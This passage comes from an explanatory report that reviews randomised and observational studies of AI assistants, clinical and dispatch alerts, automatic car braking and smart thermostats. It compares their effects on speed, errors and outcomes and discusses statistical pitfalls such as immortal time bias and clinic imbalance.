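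An AI assistant was randomly assigned to 2,895 of the workers. At the start of each chat, it drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Workers could send the draft with one click, edit it or ignore it. On an average day, workers with access used the assistant in 29 percent of their chats.

Access to the assistant shortened the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2 percent and the whole chat by 1.1 percent. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat, rather than in none, would shorten identification by 32 percent and the whole chat by 4 percent. The overall saving is small because identification took only about 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes, so even instant identification would have shortened chats by less than 8 percent. Much of the remaining time goes on getting approval from sellers or from other Alibaba systems,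 which the assistant could not speed up.

Access to the AI assistant saved 5.7 seconds per chat, of which only about 3 came from identifying the customer's problem faster. Workers who used the assistant also replied faster near the end of the chat, after its suggestions had stopped. They sent a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote shorter ones and uploaded fewer pictures. Diagnosing the problem early may therefore have helped workers direct the rest of the conversation.

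Customers' average rating of the service rose slightly, by 0.042 on a five-point scale, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points. The share who returned with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38 percent. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant gave workers no new authority over refunds or other remedies.

Workers differed widely around these averages. Ni and colleagues divided them into fifths by their ratings from before the trial and estimated the effect of access on each group.

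| Earlier customer ratings | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | −5.9% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | No clear change | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | No clear change | −0.28 |

The best-rated workers identified problems faster but served customers worse. The share of their customers who came back with the same problem also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Overreliance is an unlikely cause because this group used the assistant least, in 18 percent of chats compared with 39 percent for the lowest-rated group. Ni and colleagues also did not find that the assistant's suggestions were less accurate for the best-rated workers.

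Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. Taobao workers usually handle two or three chats at once. When the top group used the assistant, they spent more time away from each chat while dealing with others, and replied more slowly towards the end of it. Customers also came back more often within ten minutes of a chat ending. This fits the explanation, but Ni and colleagues did not randomise how workers switched between chats, and they describe the evidence as suggestive.

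Luck may also explain part of the pattern. Some workers reach the top of a four-week ranking by luck and would fall back afterwards with or without an assistant, just as some at the bottom would recover. Comparing each fifth with its own control group removes this effect only if the analysis allows each fifth a separate trend, and Ni and colleagues' equations use one trend for everybody. Luck is a weaker explanation for the slower replies, because workers were ranked by ratings rather than speed.

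Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a much larger productivity gain at a business software company. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. It was based on OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, and was introduced mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Of the 5,172 support workers studied, 1,636 received the assistant at various times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in the work of those 1,636 with changes among workers who did not yet have it.

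With the assistant, workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The average chat, which had taken 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes (8.5 percent) shorter, and workers handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved showed no clear change. Managers had decided who received the assistant and when, which could exaggerate its effect if they favoured workers who were already improving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the date each worker's team first gained access, and found nearly identical effects on speed. The company had also run a small randomised pilot, but the researchers could not identify its control group.

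As at Alibaba, weaker workers gained most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output, and small declines in the share of problems solved and in customer satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether these groups were just returning to their usual level, and found that output rose in all of them after the assistant arrived. They attribute the pattern to the model having learned from the company's best workers, so that its suggestions were new to beginners but familiar to experts.

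Workers who had used the assistant for a few months kept some of their speed gain during technical outages, finishing chats faster than they had before it was introduced. This was true of workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not of those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that workers had learned from the advice.

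### What the faster cases have in common

Information saves the most time where people would otherwise have to search for it. The software company's workers spent most of a 43-minute chat diagnosing the fault, and Google's engineers search logs and dashboards during an outage. Taobao's workers needed only 36 seconds to identify a problem, and their chats hardly became shorter. In the phishing trial, each analyst received a folder with the screenshots, links and attachments already collected, which may be why the agent's advice did not clearly make them faster. AI also brought no consistent improvement in the emergency dispatch trials that Lee and colleagues reviewed, perhaps because the call-taker hears the same call as the software.

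The operator must also be able to check the answer more quickly than they could have found it. An administrator who learns which two policies overlap can open both and compare them, and this task showed the largest time saving in the access-policy trial. But to confirm a verdict that an email is harmless, an analyst must look for signs of an attack throughout the email, as they would have done unaided. They can save time by trusting the verdict, but then they will miss the attacks that the agent missed. Diviner shows that a tool can be useful without being right most of the time, if engineers can test its leads against the evidence it supplies.

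Inexperience predicts who will benefit from AI less reliably than the customer-service studies suggest. In the access-policy trial, 129 of the 162 administrators had more than three years' experience, and experience significantly affected the results on only one measure. Yet the administrators scored just 0.15 when they looked for missing policies without help. At the software company, chats about moderately rare problems became 14 percent shorter, compared with about 10 percent for the most common problems. Experienced people can evidently gain a great deal on tasks they seldom perform or do badly.

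Everyone in the Alibaba trial had been in the job for less than a year, including the top performers, whose ratings fell. Limiting the assistant to new staff would therefore still have given it to the people it appears to have harmed. It would have been better to choose workers by their earlier performance on the same work. Managers could not have seen the problem in the average rating, which rose.

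## When have AI alerts and second opinions improved decisions and outcomes?

Even when a correct alert changes what a clinician does, the patient's health improves only if the new treatment works better than what the patient would otherwise have had. Few medical trials measure whether alerts improve patients' health. In *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024), the cardiologist Eric Topol reports that most of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by then measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found a polyp, and that none had deaths as its main measure.

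### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, a bystander can keep some blood flowing by pressing on the chest, but many bystanders need an emergency dispatcher to recognise the arrest and tell them how. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed the call and estimated every second, from the words spoken so far, how likely an arrest was. When the probability exceeded a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert, but were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician at once if they accepted it.

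Blomberg and colleagues randomly chose whether dispatchers saw the alert in 5,242 calls that the software flagged. They analysed the 654 calls that a national registry confirmed as cardiac arrests and that met their other conditions, such as nobody having started resuscitation before calling. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1 percent of these arrests, against 90.5 percent for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest. They gave instructions for chest compressions about equally often, in 65 percent of calls with the alert and 62 percent without it.

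Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software itself identified 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers identified 77.5 percent. In the trial, its alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest.

There was little room for improvement, however, because the trial could include only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, and unaided dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of those. Accepting every alert would have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. A rough calculation from their counts puts the true effect between 2 points worse and 7 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible.

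False alarms also gave dispatchers good reason to wait for their own confirmation. Only 17.8 percent of the alerts were correct, compared with 55.8 percent of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Because fewer than 1 call in 100 concerned a cardiac arrest, most alerts were false even though the software's specificity was 97.4 percent. By the formula for predictive value given earlier, it would have needed a specificity of about 99.4 percent for half its alerts to be correct.

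The 17.8 percent figure overstates how likely an alert was to be right when the dispatcher doubted it, because most of the correct alerts came in calls that dispatchers recognised as arrests anyway. In the two groups together, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 arrests that the software flagged, and they gave less than a full emergency response to 1,519 false alerts. The software was therefore right in only about 3 percent of these disagreements. Accepting every alert would have meant about 28 additional full responses for each additional arrest recognised, and 2.7 percent more ambulances sent with lights and sirens.

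The timing suggests that dispatchers kept listening after the alert. On average they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, while the control group took 22 seconds from the moment the hidden alert would have appeared. The trial did not vary the share of false alarms, so it cannot prove that false alarms were the cause. Blomberg and colleagues also regret giving the dispatchers too little training. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so their experience with one kind of call may have affected how they handled the other.

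### Second opinions in Kenyan clinics

A second opinion can cover a whole decision, rather than the single danger an alert usually warns of. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review of trials, describes one in which 50 doctors worked through standard diagnostic cases. Doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only their usual resources.

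Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians an AI second opinion on real patients. The first version of the tool, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, a language model checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can keep their original decision.

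Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records from 5,666 of those visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without it.

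The tool had much less effect in its first month. Clinicians with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as those without it, whose warnings Penda recorded but did not show. During that period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Warnings did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it. Penda made these improvements close together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

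Better records may also account for part of the fall in errors. The raters saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Errors in taking the patient's history fell most, by 32 percent, but a rater cannot tell whether the clinician never asked a question or just didn't write down the answer. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the language model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

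Patients treated with AI Consult did not clearly recover better. About eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. Some outcome measures could also look worse when care improves. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9 against 12.3 percent), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

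Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, made patients' health the main measure. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers, who have three years of training and provide most of its care, to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95 percent confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

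The records improved again in a sample of 2,000 visits, with about 70 percent higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the better plans may partly be the model's own text. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in specific actions, such as the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients.

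#### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

The raw rates are slightly worse with AI Consult but the adjusted odds are better, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The study randomized officers rather than patients, and each clinic has only a few officers, so the split within a clinic could be very uneven. Kawangware contributed 329 patients with AI Consult and 24 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If clinics with sicker patients happened to have more officers with the tool, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a result.

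| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,400 (2.3%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic but worse overall, because most of those treated with it attend the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem. Agweyu and colleagues' main analysis was an adjusted comparison, which is the better guide here. They also estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured AI Consult. However, their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 estimates are not independent confirmations.

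#### What the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that the tool would halve treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent. The earlier study gives little reason to expect so large an effect. Even if treatment errors caused every failure and AI Consult prevented 13 percent of those errors, as Korom and colleagues found, failures would fall only from 2.0 to about 1.75 percent. Detecting that drop would take roughly 140,000 patients, under the trial's own assumptions about statistical power and similarities between patients of the same officer.

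Physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about one in fifty patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most patients evidently recover despite an imperfect plan, at least within two weeks. A tool can therefore correct many of what physicians consider errors without much effect on patient outcomes.

The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began in the same company four days after the first study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult until that week. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. If those habits lasted, they would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

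#### What officers did with the red warnings

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 trial cases in which AI Consult had given a red warning. They judged the model's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

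Officers had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases and followed it fully in 195, so at least 289 of the unjustified responses must have been partial ones. An officer might, for instance, add a missing test but keep an unnecessary antibiotic. The trial used no incentives or enforcement to encourage officers to act on the warnings. Most warnings changed something, but often not enough to satisfy the panel. (Whether reviews of this kind can show that a system is ready to act is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

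### Alerts that changed what staff did

Ambulance dispatchers in Sweden sometimes have one free ambulance and two or more low-priority patients waiting for it. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested software that compares those patients using answers and notes nurses recorded during the calls. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if its confidence was higher and in orange if it was lower. The dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses and sent the ambulance. In the other half, the software calculated the risks but did not display them.

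A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient in the worst condition, according to a standard score based on vital signs such as blood pressure and breathing rate. Ambulance crews usually measured these when they arrived. With the software, 68.3 percent of choices were correct, compared with 62.5 percent without it, or about one more correct choice in every 17.

The result is fragile because the confidence interval extended to no effect, and Spangler and colleagues stopped after 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 so that a doctoral thesis could include the study. In a review of dispatch research that also covers the Danish trial, Lee and colleagues rated this trial's risk of bias as high. The trial shows where ambulances went, but not whether patients fared better as a result.

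Still, the Swedish advice had three advantages over the Danish alert. Following it did not require an extra ambulance, because the ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients anyway, whereas a dispatcher in Copenhagen who accepted a false alert sent out an ambulance and a physician unnecessarily. The Swedish software only had to rank the waiting patients, so it avoided the many false alarms that come with trying to detect a rare condition. It also combined information from several calls, whereas the Danish software analysed one conversation that the dispatcher was already hearing.

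The clearest evidence that an alert can save lives comes from a study of 15,965 hospital patients and their 39 physicians in Taiwan, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024). A program read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the patient's risk of death. For a random half of the patients, physicians could see the result and received a warning if the risk was high. The warning urged the physician to attend closely to the patient and linked to the ECG, according to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*.

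Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3 percent in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the difference is real, the system prevented one death for about every 140 patients. Physicians received warnings only for patients with high-risk ECGs, who accounted for most of the benefit. Among these patients, the hazard ratio was 0.69, and those in the alert group received more intensive care.

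Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. In the control group, a high score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so it seems to be a general sign of danger rather than a diagnosis of heart disease. Among high-risk patients, 0.2 percent died of cardiac causes with alerts and 2.4 percent without. This difference is striking, but only about a tenth of patients were high-risk, so it is based on roughly two deaths with alerts and twenty without, and the true effect could be much smaller.

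The trial randomised patients under the same physicians, so alerts could also have affected care in the control group. If intensive care beds were scarce, an alert could have moved one patient ahead of an equally sick patient in the control group, and the trial would overstate the number of lives saved overall. It would understate that number if alerts made physicians more watchful with everyone. Many of the researchers could also profit from use of the program outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

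In another randomised trial in hospital patients, AI did not lead physicians to order more follow-up scans, and death rates were similar with and without it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a program that looks for signs in the ECG that the heart is pumping weakly, which physicians can confirm with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Physicians ordered one for 17.1 percent of patients in the AI group and 17.3 percent in the control group. Within 30 days, 4.3 percent of the AI group and 4.5 percent of the control group had died.

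### The bias in comparing alerts by whether staff responded

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, compared patients at a Korean hospital whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they did not. This comparison cannot by itself show that acting on the alerts helped. The software estimates from four vital signs whether a patient on a general ward is likely to have a cardiac arrest within 24 hours. It raised an alert in 2,906 admissions. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within a day in 1,409 of these, and 1.06 percent of those patients had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07 percent in the other 1,497 admissions. In-hospital deaths were also lower when staff responded, at 1.70 percent compared with 2.74 percent.

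The response may not have caused these differences. The hospital's rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., and many of the patients without a response had arrived outside those hours, when fewer staff were available. The patients without a response were also older and in worse condition on admission. Park and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, including the day of the week, but had no data on patients' other illnesses. They also found far more arrests and deaths when staff took 20 to 24 hours to respond than when staff took less than 4, but whatever delayed the staff may also have put the patients at risk.

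Timing can make patients who receive a response to an alert appear to do better, even if the response is useless. Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert. Half are due a visit twelve hours later, the other half will get none, and the visit has no effect. In each half, 10 patients have a cardiac arrest, 4 of them within the first twelve hours. The 4 who arrest before their scheduled visit never receive it, so researchers may count them in the group without a response. That group then has 14 arrests among 504 patients (2.8 percent), while the visited group has 6 among 496 (1.2 percent). Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients can enter the visited group only by staying well until the visit.

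Park and colleagues' survival curves have this problem because they measure survival from the response for patients who received one and from the alert for everyone else. Adjusting statistically for age or illness does not correct it.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, describes a randomised English trial of software that identified people at high risk of an irregular heartbeat so that clinics could test them. Among everyone at high risk, doctors diagnosed the condition in 5.6 percent of the AI group and 4.9 percent of the control group, which is no clear difference. Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.4 percent. But people who agree to a test may differ from those who decline, and testing finds cases that would otherwise go unnoticed, so only the comparison of everyone at high risk measures the effect of offering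 the software.

A randomised trial of the Korean system is under way. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how four hospitals switched from usual care to the software in random order. The analysis will compare high-risk patients before and after the switch, whether or not staff responded to the alert. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect results in 2027. They planned the trial assuming that 6.7 percent of high-risk patients would have a cardiac arrest without the software, but in the earlier study the figure was 1.6 percent for all patients with an alert. If the rate is nearly as low this time, the trial could miss a worthwhile benefit.

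### Which links were present where outcomes improved

Of these randomised trials, only the Taiwanese one found both a change in care and fewer deaths. Its program used ECG patterns that physicians could not easily read themselves. It sent warnings directly to the responsible physician, who could order closer monitoring or intensive care, and high-risk patients received more of this care. Deaths were also common enough for a trial of 16,000 people to detect a difference.

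Each of the other trials lacked or did not measure at least one of these links. In Copenhagen the software was often right about cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway, and dispatchers did not act sooner. The program for detecting weak hearts did not lead to more scans. In Kenya officers changed their records and some of their plans, but most patients would have recovered regardless. The Swedish software improved the choice of patient, but nobody has yet shown that this improved anyone's health.

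How the information reaches staff may also matter. Kim and colleagues mention two other trials of systems that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. One system, CoMET, displayed the risk on a screen without prompting anyone to act, and patients did no better. The other, CONCERN, reduced deaths, although largely in the setting where its developers had built it. The two systems differed in more than their displays, so the comparison only weakly suggests that a direct prompt works better. Penda's experience also suggests that delivery matters, since its clinicians resolved many more red warnings once the software worked reliably and managers had begun to coach them.

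## What changes when a warning or advice system is allowed to act?

A warning helps only if somebody responds to it in time, while a system that acts does not have to wait for a person. Makers of cars, home thermostats and data-centre cooling systems have built both systems that inform a person and systems that make the adjustment themselves, so researchers can compare the two.

Only some of these systems are AI in the current sense. The data-centre systems use neural networks, which learn patterns from past operating data. Collision systems use cameras or radar, and many use machine learning to recognise the vehicle ahead, but programmed rules usually determine when they warn or brake. The thermostats in the main experiment only applied settings that the household had chosen. Simple systems can still show how much it matters whether a person or a machine carries out an action, but they are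 weaker evidence about AI whose mistakes are harder to predict.

### Collision warning and automatic braking

In US crash data, cars that only warn of a collision ahead had 16 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no such system, and cars that also brake automatically had 49 percent fewer. Aukema, Berman and colleagues obtained these figures in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* by matching police reports from 13 states with equipment records for 93 car models. They did the work for the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the US government pool their data.

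Nobody had recorded how far each car travelled, so Aukema and colleagues could not calculate crashes per mile. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, in which crashes that the equipment should not affect stand in for time on the road. A collision system helps a driver avoid hitting the car in front but has no control over the car behind. Aukema and colleagues therefore compared how often cars struck the one ahead with how often another car struck them from behind:

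reduction = 1 − (S₁ / C₁) ÷ (S₀ / C₀).

S is the number of crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead, C is the number in which another car ran into it, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the equipment. Suppose cars without the equipment strike 1,000 others for every 1,000 times another car strikes them. If equipped cars strike 510 for every 1,000 times they are struck, the reduction is 49 percent.

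If automatic braking made cars stop so abruptly that other vehicles ran into them more often, C₁ would rise and the estimate would be too high. Aukema and colleagues leave that possibility to later research.

Buyers of well-equipped cars may also drive differently from other people. The analysis adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the car's model and year, the weather, the speed limit and other factors. Such adjustments can be large. The raw counts in PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) imply that cars with lane-departure warning and lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back, ran off the road 32 percent less often than cars without them, but after adjustment the figure was 5 percent. Differences that police reports don't record could therefore still distort the comparison between cars that warn and cars that brake,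 although they would have to be large to explain the whole gap between 16 and 49 percent.

The 2025 update covered 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and again found 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes with automatic braking. The reduction grew from 46 percent in 2015–2017 models to 52 percent in 2021–2023 models. Too few newer cars had warnings alone for PARTS to estimate their effect separately, so the 16 percent figure for warnings still describes cars from 2015 to 2020. That figure is also less settled than the one for braking, since FleetOwner, a trucking magazine, gives earlier estimates of 27 percent for warnings and 50 percent for automatic braking.

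The table shows the estimated reductions, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The front-to-rear figures come from Aukema and colleagues, and the road-departure figures come from the PARTS update.

| Type of crash | Warning alone | Warning plus action |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, all | 16% (13 to 20) | 49% (48 to 50) |
| Front-to-rear, with any injury | 19% (13 to 25) | 53% (51 to 54) |
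| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal | 21% (−7 to 41) | 42% (33 to 50) |
| Single car leaving the road | 2% (−1 to 5) | 5% (3 to 8) |

Of every 100 front-to-rear crashes that would happen without either system, 84 would still happen with warnings alone and 51 with warnings and automatic braking. If the two groups of cars are otherwise comparable, automatic braking prevents about 39 percent of the crashes that warnings do not.

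The short time available probably explains much of this. In one US government test, a car at 45 mph approaches another moving at 20 mph and must slow down without the driver's help. The gap closes by about 11 metres a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning loses about 17 metres before braking. Car models that failed this test prevented fewer crashes on the road, according to PARTS.

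Letting a system act helps less when it has trouble sensing the danger. Aukema and colleagues found that automatic braking prevented 50 percent of front-to-rear crashes on straight roads but 34 percent on curves, where the sensors may lose the vehicle ahead. In the PARTS update, automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the crashes it targets by only 9 percent.

The results for lane systems are harder to interpret. Lane-departure warning alone had no clear effect, and warning plus steering had a small one, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the data do not establish that adding steering is better. The records also list only what the factory installed, not whether drivers used it. Aukema and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers may switch lane systems off about half the time, so the figures measure the effect of owning the equipment and probably understate the effect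 of using it.

A later PARTS analysis, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55 percent. Lane warning alone again had no significant effect at any level of injury.

### Why warnings did as well as braking in trucks

Large trucks are an exception to the pattern in cars. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash rates* (Teoh, 2021) compared trucks that 62 companies operated on US highways between 2017 and 2019. Trucks with only warnings had 44 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than trucks with neither system, and trucks with automatic braking had 41 percent fewer. For crashes of all types, the rates were 22 percent lower with warnings and 12 percent lower with automatic braking.

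Teoh had mileage data and video of each crash, which the car studies lacked. He also compared trucks from the same companies, according to *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), published by his employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). But his study was far smaller, with about 2,000 crashes, and companies still chose which trucks to equip.

The rear-end results are nearly the same, so the advantage for warnings comes from the total number of crashes. Part of that advantage could be due to other safety features, which Teoh suspects some of the trucks had. Trucks with either front system also had fewer sideswipes and ran off the road less often, although the front systems seldom intervened in such crashes.

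IIHS had expected automatic braking to outperform warnings, as it does in cars, and suggests that differences in the drivers or the particular systems may explain why it didn't. If professional drivers respond to warnings more reliably than ordinary motorists, automatic braking would prevent fewer additional crashes.

Both systems also failed to respond in most of the rear-end crashes that still happened. In the videos, the warning systems had alerted the driver in 31 percent of these crashes, and the braking systems had intervened in 43 percent. Allowing a system to brake would not prevent crashes it fails to respond to, though better detection might prevent some of them.

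### Price information and automatic thermostats

Researchers have used random assignment to compare information with automation in homes, whereas car studies compare vehicles that different people chose to buy. *Information versus Automation and Implications for Dynamic Pricing* (Bollinger and Hartmann, 2018) analyses an experiment that an electricity company in the southern United States ran in summer 2011. When electricity was most expensive, automatic thermostats cut demand more than twice as much as price information did.

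The 2,210 households in the analysis had agreed to take part. A control group paid the same price at all hours. The others paid about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour at most times, more on weekday afternoons, and 46 cents in occasional "critical" periods, which the company could announce two hours ahead. Some of these households could follow prices and their own consumption on a website, and some also had a display at home. Others had a thermostat that responded to the price automatically, based on how the household had chosen to balance comfort against savings.

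Households in the control group used an average of 3.68 kilowatts during critical periods. The table shows how much less the other groups used, in kilowatts.

| Equipment | Fixed afternoon price | Afternoon price that varied by day |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Website and home display | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Website and automatic thermostat | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| All three | 0.99 | 1.17 |

The thermostat reduced demand by about 31 percent, compared with 9 to 14 percent for information alone. Adding the display to the website had no clear benefit, and households with all three did no better than those with just the website and thermostat.

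Information seems to have changed people's habits without making them respond to each day's price. Bollinger and Hartmann compared demand at different prices under similar conditions, using the control group to account for hot weather and other influences. Price significantly affected demand in 5 of 16 comparisons for households with a display, but in 15 of 16 for those with an automatic thermostat. A household with a display might choose a warmer setting for the whole summer and then ignore the daily prices. The company would save some electricity but could not count on an extra reduction on the afternoons when it needed one.

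The experiment compared automation with a fairly weak form of information. The website and display showed prices and consumption but did not recommend a temperature. Installers also helped households set up the automatic thermostats. People with ordinary programmable thermostats could have chosen a warmer setting from 2 p.m., when the higher price began, and Bollinger and Hartmann note that teaching them to do so might have narrowed the difference. Because of installation problems, 173 households did not receive their assigned equipment, but a statistical correction gave similar results.

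Automation may save people effort but earn them little money. Bollinger and Hartmann estimate that adding an automatic thermostat was worth $27 over the summer to a household that already had a website and display. At a cost of $250, the thermostat would take about nine years to pay for itself. The electricity company would gain more than $800 over the life of the device, because lower peaks in demand would let it postpone investment in new capacity.

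Harding and Lamarche also compared information with automation in a randomised trial, *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology* (2016). Informed households with smart thermostats used up to 48 percent less electricity at peak times. They moved a substantial part of their consumption to cheaper hours, so their total use fell by less than their peak use.

#### Comfort and overrides

In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) measured comfort as well as electricity use, which alone cannot show whether residents were worse off. They studied 2,133 homes in Ontario that already had Ecobee smart thermostats. In August 2019, Ecobee invited 1,319 randomly chosen households from this group to turn on new software. One of its features cooled the home while electricity was cheap, then let it get 1 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than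 usual when electricity was expensive.

The feature cut the air conditioner's running time between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. by about 44 minutes a day, or 88 percent. Ontario households had paid time-dependent prices by default since 2012 and could have changed their thermostat schedules themselves. The large effect suggests that many had not, although the experiment had no group that received only advice.

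Although the feature removed a daily task, only 367 of the invited households activated it. Most of the others accepted the software but did not complete the setup steps asking for their electricity supplier and type of tariff, probably because many did not know the answers. Averaged over all invited households, the saving was only about 12 minutes a day.

Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's usual preferred temperature, counting only hours when sensors detected somebody at home. The feature increased this gap by 0.20 to 0.25 degrees on average during the expensive hours. The increase was concentrated in the one-third of homes where people were usually home during the day.

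Across the whole sample, including homes without the feature, people overrode their thermostats on about 5 percent of summer days. Doing so while the feature was running cancelled that day's savings. There is some evidence that overrides were rare because people were content rather than inattentive. Records from the previous summer show discomfort rising sharply just before people changed the setting, so residents evidently noticed when a room became too warm and knew how to cool it. They also rarely switched the feature off permanently.

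### Data-centre cooling

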